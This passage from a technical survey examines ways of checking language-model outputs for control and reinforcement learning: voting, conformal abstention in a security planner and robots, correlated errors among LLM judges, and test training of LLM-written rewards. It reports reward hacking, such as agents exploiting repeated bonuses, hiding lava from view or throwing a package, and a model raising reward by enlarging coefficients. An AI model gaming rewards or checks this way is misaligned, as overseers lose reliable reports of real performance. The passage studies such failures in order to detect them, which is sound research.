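A schema checks one answer at a time, so it can't show whether the model would answer differently on a second call. Asking the same question several times can reveal this. If five calls return setpoints between 20.8 and 21.2 °C, it hardly matters which one the controller uses. If they range from 17 to 24 °C, any single answer would have depended partly on chance, and the software can decline to act on any of them.

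### Voting, averaging and rejecting

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote. Researchers call this self-consistency when the model reasons step by step before each answer and the software counts only the final answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote over 40 answers raised the score of an older model, PaLM 540B, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics.

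Voting works well when errors are random. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 94% of the time. Picking the most common answer can help even a model that is right only 30% of the time, as long as no single wrong answer is as common as the right one.

Voting lowers accuracy when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time with five answers and 21% with fifteen. This fits the conclusion of *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) that the main benefit of sampling is robustness to random local failures.

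When the answers are numbers, software can combine them by taking the mean or the median. The mean of 21, 21, 21, 21 and 31 is 23, while the median is 21, so the median is less affected by an occasional outlier. Neither works well if the answers fall into two groups. The mean of 17, 17, 17, 24 and 24 is 19.8, a temperature that suits neither an empty room nor a full one. The median is 17, which hides the disagreement. The problem is more serious for a vehicle that could pass an obstacle on either side, because averaging "left" and "right" would steer it straight into the obstacle.

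Commands with several fields need a vote on the whole command, because voting on each field separately can produce a command the model never proposed. For example, if the three answers are "room 301, heat, 18", "room 301, cool, 25" and "room 302, heat, 25", separate votes produce "room 301, heat, 25".

The remaining option is to reject the answers if they differ too much. A heating supervisor might accept the median only if the highest and lowest setpoints are within 1 °C of each other, and otherwise keep the last valid setting. The same rule could catch random jumps in reward weights, but not jumps that the model makes every time the prompt changes slightly.

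### When two answers count as the same

A vote needs a rule for deciding whether two answers match. A plain text comparison treats "21" and "21.0" as different. Programs designed to recognise equal expressions also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

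Exact equality is usually the wrong test for whether setpoints agree. No two of 20.8, 20.9, 21.1 and 24 °C are equal, though the first three are practically the same. A tolerance of 0.5 °C would count those three as agreeing, but the right tolerance depends on the plant. In the simple room model used earlier, gains of 19 and 21 differ by about a tenth, yet the temperature settles with one and diverges with the other.

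Code is harder to compare. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that ordinary voting assumes simple outputs such as labels or numbers. Two reward functions can look different but calculate the same thing, or differ by one minus sign and train opposite behaviour. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes an alternative called Universal Self-Consistency, in which a language model judges which answers are consistent instead of taking a vote. This works for any text, but the judging model can make mistakes too.

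A more direct test for reward functions is to run them all on the same recorded states and compare their outputs. The software should remove differences of scale before comparing them, because multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change the best policy.

### Disagreement about a reward term

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, uses disagreement to decide which parts of a reward function need more work. The system, called CoUR, has a language model write several versions of each term, such as the speed, stability and smoothness terms for a walking robot. It then gives each term an uncertainty score:

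U = 1 − max(S_text, S_semantic)

S_text measures how similar the versions are as strings of characters, and S_semantic measures how similar they are in meaning, using numerical representations from CodeBERT, a model trained on code. For terms with a high U, the language model writes alternatives and the system keeps the most consistent one. CoUR then tunes each term's weights and thresholds separately, using the results of earlier trials to choose the next values.

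On nine simulated robot tasks, CoUR averaged 5.62, Text2Reward 2.78 and Eureka 2.66, on a scale where a human-written reward scores 1.00. On 20 two-handed manipulation tasks, CoUR succeeded 65.6% of the time and Text2Reward 56.9%.

CoUR scored twice as high as Text2Reward, but the uncertainty score probably explains only a small part of this lead. With the uncertainty score, CoUR needed 20% fewer training iterations to reach the same performance. Tuning the terms separately doesn't explain the doubled score either, because it improved the score on the robot tasks by 12.4%, and CoUR would still have scored about 5.0 without it.

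U also measures similarity, not correctness, and it can miss a reversed sign. If two versions of a 40-character term differ only in a plus or minus sign, they share 39 of 40 characters, so S_text is about 0.975. The formula uses the larger of the two similarities, so U cannot exceed 0.025, and CoUR would treat the term as settled. If every version has the same wrong sign, U is zero.

### A security planner that abstains

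In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) tested abstention in incident response, the work of restoring a computer network after a cyberattack. The model works in a loop, in which it reads the state of the network, proposes an action and takes that action into account when it proposes the next one. The setting is not a physical plant, though, and the planner only advises a human operator.

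Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it does not shorten the expected time to completion:

E[Tₜ₊₁ | a₀, …, aₜ] ≥ E[Tₜ | a₀, …, aₜ₋₁]

Here aₜ is the action at stage t, and Tₜ is the time remaining at that stage if every later action is the best possible. Patching a vulnerability that does not exist and shutting down a server unrelated to the attack are both hallucinations under this definition. The definition is broad, since a pointless action counts even if the model invented nothing.

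Nobody can calculate these expectations during an attack, so the planner uses disagreement as a warning sign:

1. The language model proposes N actions.
2. The same model predicts the time Tᵢ that would remain after each one.
3. Software calculates a consistency score from the predictions and their mean: λ = exp(−(β/N) Σ(Tᵢ − mean)²).
4. If λ is at or below a threshold γ, the planner abstains. Otherwise it picks the action with the shortest predicted time.
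5. After abstaining, it gathers feedback on the action it would have picked, for example by trying it in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. It adds the feedback to the prompt and returns to step 1.

The score λ is 1 when all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out, at a rate set by the constant β. With β = 0.1, predictions of 10, 11 and 12 have a mean of 11 and squared deviations of 1, 0 and 1, so λ = exp(−0.1 × 2/3) ≈ 0.94. Predictions of 5, 12 and 25 have a mean of 14 and squared deviations of 81, 4 and 121, so λ = exp(−0.1 × 206/3) ≈ 0.001.

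The experiments used three candidates and much stricter settings, with both β and γ at 0.9. Under these settings, predictions of 10, 11 and 12 score 0.55, and predictions of 10, 10 and 11 score 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, the planner acts only when all three are identical.

The score compares predicted times rather than the actions themselves, which avoids having to match differently worded actions. But if one candidate is much better than the others, accurate predictions will differ, and the planner may abstain even though it has found a good action. The score can also be close to 1 when all three candidates share a false premise. For example, if the model identifies the wrong server as the source of the problem, all three may isolate that server with the same predicted time.

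### What the planner achieved

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on 25 incidents from four public datasets of cyberattacks. They considered an incident over once the response had contained the attack, established its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, secured the system against a repeat and restored services. They measured recovery time in actions rather than minutes.

The planner used a fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters and needed 12.02 actions on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models used without the framework, needed 16.21. The planner therefore needed 26% fewer actions on average, and the paper reports a reduction of up to 30%.

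Some of the advantage comes from fine-tuning. In *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) describe an earlier system, which they built by training the same base model on 68,000 incidents. It chose among several candidates by predicted recovery time. It never abstained but still shortened recovery by up to 22% compared with larger models.

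When the researchers removed the new planner's predictions and its learning from feedback, the average number of actions rose from 12 to 21. When they removed abstention, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. Abstention therefore prevented errors, while most of the reduction in actions came from the other two parts. The planner requested feedback 2.24 times on average, and 1.13 of those requests were unnecessary.

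### What the calibration proof guarantees

To set the threshold, Hammar and colleagues collected 100 sets of candidates in which the planner would have picked a hallucinated action. They calculated λ for each set and sorted the values in ascending order. The threshold is the value in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − κ)⌉, where n is the number of sets and κ is the maximum error probability. With n = 100 and κ = 0.05, that is the 96th value.

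The proof uses ranks. If a new hallucinated set comes from the same source as the other 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 possible positions among their scores. Only five positions are above the 96th value, so the chance that the planner acts is 5/101, or just under 5%. With 100 examples, the lowest bound available is 1/101, about 1%. To guarantee a lower rate, the planner has to abstain every time.

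This limits how often the planner acts when the candidate is hallucinated. It does not limit the share of executed actions that are hallucinated, which also depends on how many good candidates the planner accepts. If 20% of candidates are hallucinated and the planner accepts 5% of those, then accepted hallucinations make up 1% of all candidates.

- If it accepts 60% of the good candidates, they make up 48% of all candidates. The hallucinated share of executed actions is 1/49, or about 2%.
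- If it accepts only 5% of the good candidates, they make up 4%. The hallucinated share is 1/5, or 20%, the same as with no check at all.

The proof holds for any consistency score, including a random number. A random score would still meet the 5% bound, but it would accept good and bad candidates equally often and produce the 20% result. Experiments therefore have to show whether λ is useful.

The bound also applies to only one set of candidates at a time. If the model keeps proposing hallucinated actions and each set has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one set passes within five rounds is about 23%. Feedback should improve the later candidates, but it also makes them different from the ones used for calibration.

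The published averages suggest that more than 5% of hallucinated candidates got through. At 2% of 12 actions, the planner carried out about 0.24 hallucinated actions per incident. If the feedback counts are also per incident, about 1.1 requests were necessary and presumably stopped a hallucinated action, which would mean that roughly 18% of the hallucinated candidates passed. This rough estimate comes from rounded figures, but it is a reason to measure the rate in use rather than rely on the calibration alone.

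A second proof shows that feedback eventually leads to a good action if the model already picks each action with exactly the probability that it is the best one given the evidence. That is a strong assumption for any language model. In the experiments, improvement levelled off after about eight rounds of feedback.

### Robots that ask for help

The threshold calculation is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to set a reliable cutoff. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) had already applied it to robots in a system called KnowNo. In one example, a robot is asked to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

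KnowNo first has a language model write four possible next steps, and software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model chooses by letter, and the software reads the probability of each letter. Ren and colleagues did this for 400 scenarios with known answers and found the cutoff that the right option reaches in the desired share of cases. In a new scenario, every option above the cutoff goes into a prediction set. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

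Suppose the cutoff is 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.9, the robot goes ahead. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest probability that the right option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

KnowNo's guarantee is more useful than the security planner's because it covers all scenarios, not only those in which the model is wrong. With a target success rate of 85%, at most about 15% of tasks should fail. When a robot arm sorted toy food with a target of 75%, 76% of its plans were right, compared with 41% when it never asked for help. But it asked a person for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. A simpler rule with the same success rate asked at 72% of steps.

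KnowNo asks for help more often when it uses a worse language model. In a kitchen task, it asked 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% of the time with GPT-3.5, which favoured the last two options in the list. The plans met the target success rate with both models.

Even this guarantee does little to limit how often a robot is wrong when it acts without asking. In the kitchen test with PaLM 2, 13% of plans failed and the robot acted without asking in 33% of trials. If all the failures happened in those trials, 39% of the plans in them were wrong. The true figure may be much lower, but the guarantee doesn't rule out 39%.

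The guarantee also assumes that new scenarios resemble the calibration examples, that people answer correctly and that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately. If a camera system labels the metal bowl as plastic, the language model can still be confident, in which case the robot will not ask for help.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a version that estimated probabilities from 20 separate answers. That version sometimes did well but took 20 times as long. In some scenarios the right option did not appear in any of the 20 answers, so the person who could have chosen it never saw it.

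Later methods are designed to ask people for help less often. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tune the language model with a penalty that applies when the prediction set contains the right action and at least one other. They report fewer requests for help than with other training methods. *CovNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, uses conformal prediction to choose between a quick answer and slower deliberation. The extra reasoning saves human effort, but it takes time and may repeat the original mistake.

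### Why agreeing answers can all be wrong

All these methods treat agreement as a sign of correctness, and it is a stronger sign when the answers fail independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

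The number of effectively independent votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and every vote counts in full. If the models always fail on the same questions, φ is 1 and the whole panel is worth one vote. Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

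If its members' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as its best member. In other tests, the best single model beat the vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with 15 models.

| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
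| Sentence relations, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

An engineer needs a test with known answers to identify the best model, so a vote may still be sensible when no such test exists. But the vote discards many correct answers. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

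Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's main test, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the correlation between errors, and step-by-step reasoning increased it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong, so better models may not solve the problem.

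Kohli's tasks all involved choosing from a short list, and people disagreed about many of the answers. But human panels provided four to six effective votes on the same questions, so difficulty alone can't explain the correlation. The correlation could be higher or lower for setpoints or reward code.

Disagreement is still a useful warning. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when they disagreed. A system that acted only on unanimous answers would have cut its error rate from 28% to 9%, but it would have abstained on about two thirds of the questions. That 9% is far above the 0.02% expected if the models' errors were independent.

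Agreement among answers from a single model can be weaker evidence still. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. These are old models and unusually hard questions, so the rates will not apply directly to a heating supervisor. But an engineer using agreement to measure confidence should first test it on the plant's own decisions.

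### The cost in delay

Generating several answers takes longer than generating one unless the calls run in parallel. Five requests in sequence would take ThermoLLM about 20 seconds, which is harmless in a 15-minute interval. Five rounds would take the traffic-signal system of Guo and colleagues about 45 seconds, which is longer than its longest green phase. The security planner's time per decision rose in proportion to the number of candidates on sequential hardware but stayed almost constant when several processors shared the work.

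Ping, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models-Enabled UAV Swarm*, recommend repeated runs and a safe fallback when a drone's language model has low confidence. They did not test the proposal, and they warn that these measures increase costs and lengthen missions.

Abstaining also adds delay, probably most often in unusual conditions, when the old setting is most likely to be wrong. A building's heating can usually stay at its old setting through several rejected answers. But a drone flying towards a tree can't safely keep following its last command, so its fallback has to be an action such as stopping and hovering.

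## Test training and diagnosis of a proposed reward

Engineers can test a proposed reward function by briefly training a policy on it in a simulator and measuring whether the policy does the intended task. This can reveal an error that comparing several answers would miss because they all contain it.

### From sandbox to diagnosis

Wang and colleagues built such a test for the grid worlds in which their agent learned to walk in circles. It works as follows:

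1. A language model writes a reward function from a description of the task. The function adds bonuses, known as shaping, to the basic reward for finishing.
2. Software runs the function on made-up inputs in a sandbox, a closed environment that allows only a few basic operations. If the code fails, the model receives the error message and can try again up to three times.
3. PPO trains a policy on the reward for 500 episodes.
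4. Software records the average reward per episode and the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task. If that share is at least 95%, testing ends.
5. Otherwise, the software compares the two numbers with fixed thresholds. The model receives its old code, the numbers and any warnings, and writes a revision.
6. After at most three tests, PPO trains a new policy from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

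The sandbox stops code that crashes or attempts a forbidden operation, and it does this without any training. In one experiment, it accepted 80 functions from DeepSeek V4 Pro and rejected 29 attempts. Software could not find a function in 14 of the rejected attempts, and 11 tried to import forbidden modules.

The later steps look for rewards that run but teach the wrong thing. When Wang and colleagues read the generated functions, they found two common faults and a rarer one. In **reward flooding**, small repeated bonuses outweigh the reward for finishing. In a **misunderstood interface**, the code uses the wrong action number or a field that does not exist. In **weak shaping**, the bonuses are too small to guide the agent. The automatic warnings depend only on the two measured numbers:

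| Warning | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 10% |
| Learning has stalled | Not used | Between 10% and 70%, with little improvement over more than 1,000 episodes |

The agent that earned 0.02 for every forward move fits the first rule. It needs only 26 such moves in an episode to exceed 0.5, and it completed the task about 5% of the time. The standard test is too short for the third rule ever to apply.

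The software has no rule for a misunderstood interface. If a bonus meant for picking up a key rewards dropping it instead, the software may report possible reward hacking, but the model still has to identify the cause.

The procedure can also send an untested function into full training. If the third test fails, the model revises the function once more, and no test follows this last revision.

### Results on the grid worlds

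Wang and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives average success rates after full training.

| Task | No shaping | First reward, unrevised | Revised reward | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 (key, door, goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor (three stages in a corridor) | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
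| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap (reach the goal, avoid lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms (find the goal) | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most where an agent without bonuses almost never reached the goal. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the agent already succeeded fairly often without bonuses, and every kind of shaping lowered its average. In LavaGap, the ten-point drop with the revised reward could be chance, because results varied widely between seeds, but the 26-point drop with the unrevised reward is less likely to be.

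The procedure can't detect when the generated bonuses make an agent perform worse, because it never trains an agent without them for comparison. A success rate of 54% triggers no warning, even if the agent would have succeeded more often without the bonuses.

Success on DoorKey-8×8 also depends far more on the choice of reward function than on the random seed. Wang and colleagues trained five generated functions with five seeds each, and differences between the functions accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the estimate was 7%. These rough estimates suggest that repairing the reward can't help much when most of the variation has other sources.

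### What the warnings contribute

The revised rewards came with more training, extra attempts and better instructions, any of which could explain the gains. Wang and colleagues tested each explanation separately.

| What happened after the first reward | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| No revision, but as many training episodes as the full procedure | 57.9% | 54.8% |
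| Revision from the numbers alone | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Revision from the numbers and a fixed list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision from the numbers, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three independent rewards, no revision | 92.3% | 60.1% |

Numbers alone were poor feedback because a success rate of 10%, for example, does not indicate what to change in the reward. On KeyCorridor, the revised rewards did no better than the originals.

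The fixed list recovered much of the difference. Its advice is to avoid giving bonuses at every step and to track the agent's position, and it also corrects a likely confusion about action numbers. This is useful advice for almost any reward in these grid worlds, whatever the test found.

The evidence that the warnings themselves help is weak. They appear to add 10 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference is statistically clear. Almost all of the DoorKey-8×8 gap comes from one seed, on which the agent succeeded 1% of the time without the warnings and 100% with them.

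A published example also suggests that the warnings are not always needed to fix a reward. The first reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key before the door was open. The agent succeeded in 29% of test episodes, which is too high to trigger either of the first two warnings. The next version dropped the repeated bonus, most likely because the list advises against bonuses at every step, and success rose to 67%. After two more revisions, the fully trained agent succeeded 99% of the time.

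Choosing the best of three independent rewards did almost as well on DoorKey-8×8. It needs the same test training but no diagnosis, so much of the benefit seems to come from measuring success and discarding bad rewards.

### The same instructions for three models

In the main experiment, the model that revised its reward had also received better guidance than the model that wrote only one reward. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison, giving both models a complete description of the interface and the same advice. The complete description eliminated invented fields and invalid action numbers.

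| Model | Task | First reward | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which guards against flukes when researchers run several tests. But the experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit, so these results don't show that revision is useless. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, revision improved four of the ten runs and left six unchanged. If revision had no effect, four changed runs would all move in the same direction 2 times in 16, or 12.5% of the time. The correction multiplies that figure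 by six to give 75%, far above the usual limit of 5%.

The better instructions may have helped more than the revisions. Haiku's first rewards scored about 21 points higher on both tasks than in the main experiment, but the model wrote the two sets of rewards separately, so chance may account for some of the difference. Documenting the interface also takes much less compute than test training.

Wang and colleagues also compared diagnosis with a simple search that used the same number of model calls and training episodes. In the search, Haiku wrote two rewards and revised them using only the test results, and the software kept the best one. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis. Neither difference is statistically clear. One practical advantage of the search is that it tests every reward function before full training.

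### False alarms

Early in training, an agent with a good reward can appear to be reward hacking. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 once for the key and 0.5 once for the door. An agent that has learned to get both bonuses but can't yet find the goal receives 1.0 with a success rate near zero. The software warns of possible reward hacking, and the model may remove bonuses that were working.

This may have happened on KeyCorridor. In a test with three seeds, removing the reward-hacking warning raised success from 71% to 100%. But removing the warning about stalled learning lowered success from 71% to 18%, even though that warning could never have appeared. Since results can differ by 53 points when the procedure is effectively unchanged, the 29-point increase is weak evidence that removing the reward-hacking warning helped. Other small reruns of the standard procedure on KeyCorridor averaged between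 35% and 55%, so the headline figure of 86.7% may be optimistic.

Longer tests could reduce false alarms by giving the agent time to finish the task. With 800 test episodes instead of 500, success on KeyCorridor rose from 40% to 100%, but again with only three seeds.

The warnings failed on two simulated running robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. These tasks have no finish line, so the software recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot ran. Zero success alongside an average reward of around 2,000 triggered a reward-hacking warning in every test, and the model kept removing useful parts of the reward. Hopper then scored 525, compared with 882 when it trained for the same number of episodes on its ordinary reward.

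Wang and colleagues then replaced the success rule with one that compares the reward in the first and second halves of the test and gives a warning if it falls by more than 10% or changes by less than 5%. The false alarms stopped, but performance did not clearly improve. HalfCheetah scored 2,215, about the same as with an unrevised reward (2,190), and Hopper scored 472 after a shorter final run.

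### Comparing a new reward with the current one

A control run can show whether a new reward is an improvement. *LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) uses one to decide whether to change the reward during training. The agents must find and collect food together in a grid world. At two points in training, software makes seven copies of the agents. Six copies continue with different rewards proposed by a language model, and the seventh keeps the current reward. After a short period, a fixed rule, rather than the language model, decides which reward to use. It compares how well each copy does at the original task and adopts a new reward only if the improvement over the seventh copy is stable.

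In one published run, the rule selected a new reward at the first point but kept the current one at the second, because the best proposal was almost level with it. The winning copy's agents, which have already had time to adapt to the new reward, also take over. This should avoid some of the problems the satellite controller had when its weights suddenly changed.

On the largest map, with three agents and four food items, the average score during training was 0.72, compared with 0.58 with a reward that a language model had chosen at the start and 0.42 without shaping. With another training method, every approach did badly on that map, and the best peak score was 0.10. The differences were small on most of the easier maps.

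In the standard setting, the 14 short runs used for the comparisons took 4.2 million steps in total, about twice as many as the main training run's 2.05 million. The search for a first reward took another 5.1 million. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a short run can't perfectly predict long-term results. This may have been a problem in the satellite experiments too.

### Other checks on a reward

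**Review by a language model** happens before any training. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward code for the video game Minecraft and then review it in a separate call. The review checked whether the code matched its stated purpose, met the requirements and accounted for the game's rules. If the review found a fault, GPT-4 revised the code, up to three times.

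In a search for diamonds, review raised the success rate from 35.1% to 40.5%. When another model was already analysing failed attempts, review raised it only from 43.1% to 45.2%. If the code penalises touching "magma" but the game calls the material "lava", the code runs but the penalty never applies. The reviewer can catch this mistake by checking the code's names against those in its prompt, but it is less likely to notice a false assumption that it shares with the writer.

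Some faults showed up only after training. One reward in the same project penalised the agent for having lava in view. The agent learned to look up or down so that the lava disappeared from the screen, and it stopped exploring properly. Li and colleagues found this by examining failed attempts, and the next version restricted where the agent could look.

**Returning to an earlier version** limits the damage from a bad revision. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds rewards from a stored pool of smaller functions. In each round, a language model proposes three revised pools, and software trains a policy with each. The software discards any pool that scores more than 0.1 below the best result so far. If all three fail, it restores the previous pool and gives the model a record of the failures. Because the comparison is always with the best result, the software also catches a series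 of small declines once they total more than 0.1.

MLREF's average score was 25.2% higher than the best competing method's on seven tasks the paper groups as locomotion, and 6.6% higher on ten manipulation tasks. But these figures are for the whole system, and although Liu and colleagues tested versions without the pool, the model's analysis of earlier results or the automatic choice of weights, they never removed only the return to earlier versions. MLREF had the highest score on only six of the 17 tasks, and on one robot-hand task it scored 11.75 while Eureka scored 17.11.

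**Monitoring during training** can show when a reward needs revision. *MIRA* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2025) uses two loops. The inner loop trains the policy together with a network that combines the generated reward terms to match the task's real outcomes. The outer loop checks for signs of unhealthy learning and has the language model edit the reward code only when it finds them. On simulated robot tasks, this corrected faulty initial rewards and led to faster learning and better final performance than other reward-design methods. Monitoring may reduce the number of model calls, but it has the same problem as the fixed warnings, since slow progress can look like a fault.

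### Harms that the success measure does not record

All these tests depend on a measure of success that is independent of the reward. Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* that a language model that receives only the total reward as feedback can raise it by enlarging the coefficients, even if the robots behave no better.

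Even an independent measure of success can miss problems it wasn't designed to detect. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The official measure depends only on whether the package arrives. When trained with a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package to the target instead. This counted as a success, although throwing might damage a real package.

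Lee and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, watch videos of the trained robot. The model scored the robot on each part of the instruction and explained what had gone wrong. In one round, the robot leaned its torso against the package to move it, so the next reward gave credit for forward movement only when both hands touched the package.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate how closely the robots followed their instructions. Across four humanoid tasks, Eureka's policies succeeded 52% of the time and were rated 0.47 out of 1. With video analysis, the success rate was 42%, but the rating was 0.70. In a separate test on two tasks, adding video analysis raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82. These ratings come from a model rather than people, and GPT-4.1 may share some blind spots with GPT-5, which analysed the videos during reward design.

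Engineers can spot a thrown package on video, but not stale air in an office. If they test a heating and ventilation reward by measuring only energy use and room temperature, a policy that saves energy by letting in less outdoor air, as GPT-5 did in the ventilation simulation, could pass the test.

A longer list of measurements reduces this problem. For robots that move in formation, Yao and colleagues gave the language model five results after each round of training: the success rate, the number of times a robot came too close to an obstacle, the error in the formation, the time taken and the average acceleration. A robot that narrowly misses an obstacle still counts towards the success rate, but the second measure records the near miss. Someone still has to think of each danger in advance, and the simulator has to reproduce it.

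## Stability and safety checks before an output reaches the plant

When a language model proposes a controller or a new controller setting, engineers can often calculate how the plant will respond before applying it. Some checks on controllers are mathematical proofs, whereas test training can only sample a policy's behaviour. Each proof applies to one property and one model of the plant.

### Four checks

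**The pole test** is for linear models, in which doubling every deviation doubles the response. Such a model has the form ẋ = Ax + Bu. Here x lists the plant's deviations from its targets, ẋ is their rate of change, u is the command, and the matrices A and B describe the plant. With a controller u = Kx, the loop becomes ẋ = (A + BK)x. Engineers call the eigenvalues of A + BK the poles of the loop, and the loop settles from every starting point if

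every pole has a negative real part.

The real part of a pole determines how quickly a deviation dies away, and an imaginary part makes the plant oscillate as it settles. In a model that advances in steps, the magnitude of every pole must be below 1 instead. The factor 1 − 0.1K in the earlier room example was such a pole.

**A Lyapunov function** can cover nonlinear behaviour over a wider region. It is a formula V(x) that equals zero at the target and is positive everywhere else, much like stored energy. The condition is

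V̇(x) < 0 for every x in the region except the target.

If V falls everywhere inside a boundary of constant V, except at the target itself, a plant that starts inside that boundary approaches the target. For example, the plant ẋ = −x + x³ passes the pole test because the cubic term is negligible very close to zero, which leaves a pole at −1. With V = x², however, V̇ = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative only when x is between −1 and 1. The plant therefore settles at zero if it starts at 0.9 but diverges if it starts at 1.1.

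A published Lyapunov analysis can prove less than its summary suggests. In *LLMs-guided adaptive compensator* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a language model designed a correction to an existing robot controller. When the velocity error e₂ is positive, the Lyapunov function V decreases only if 1.02e₁ + e₂ > 15, where e₁ is the position error. This excludes every small error, so the analysis does not show that the robot settles at its target. The analysis also sets the plant's response to commands at 1, although in the paper's model it can fall to 0, where the correction has no effect. The experiments are better evidence, since the correction outperformed conventional adaptive controllers on soft and humanoid robots.

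**Simulation over varied conditions** can include delays, actuator limits and other details that are hard to handle in a proof. An output passes if no run breaks a requirement. Even if 50 independent random runs all succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. With 512 successful runs, the figure is about 0.6%. Neither figure accounts for conditions that the simulator leaves out.

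**Model checking** examines every state that a policy can reach in a finite model, which lists the states, the possible actions and the probability of each next state. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives this example of a condition for a robot:

P≥0.99(¬collision U goal)

This means the robot has at least a 99% chance of avoiding collisions until it reaches its goal. Software computes the probability from the whole model, so it can find rare failures that random runs would miss. But the number of states grows very quickly with the number of sensors. Ten sensors with 100 possible readings each have 10²⁰ combinations.

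### A certified controller that overshoots

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, let a language model choose the specifications but not the controller. Their system, S2C, works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, turns a written request into numbers, such as a settling time and a limit on the effect of disturbances.
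2. A conventional solver computes the controller K.
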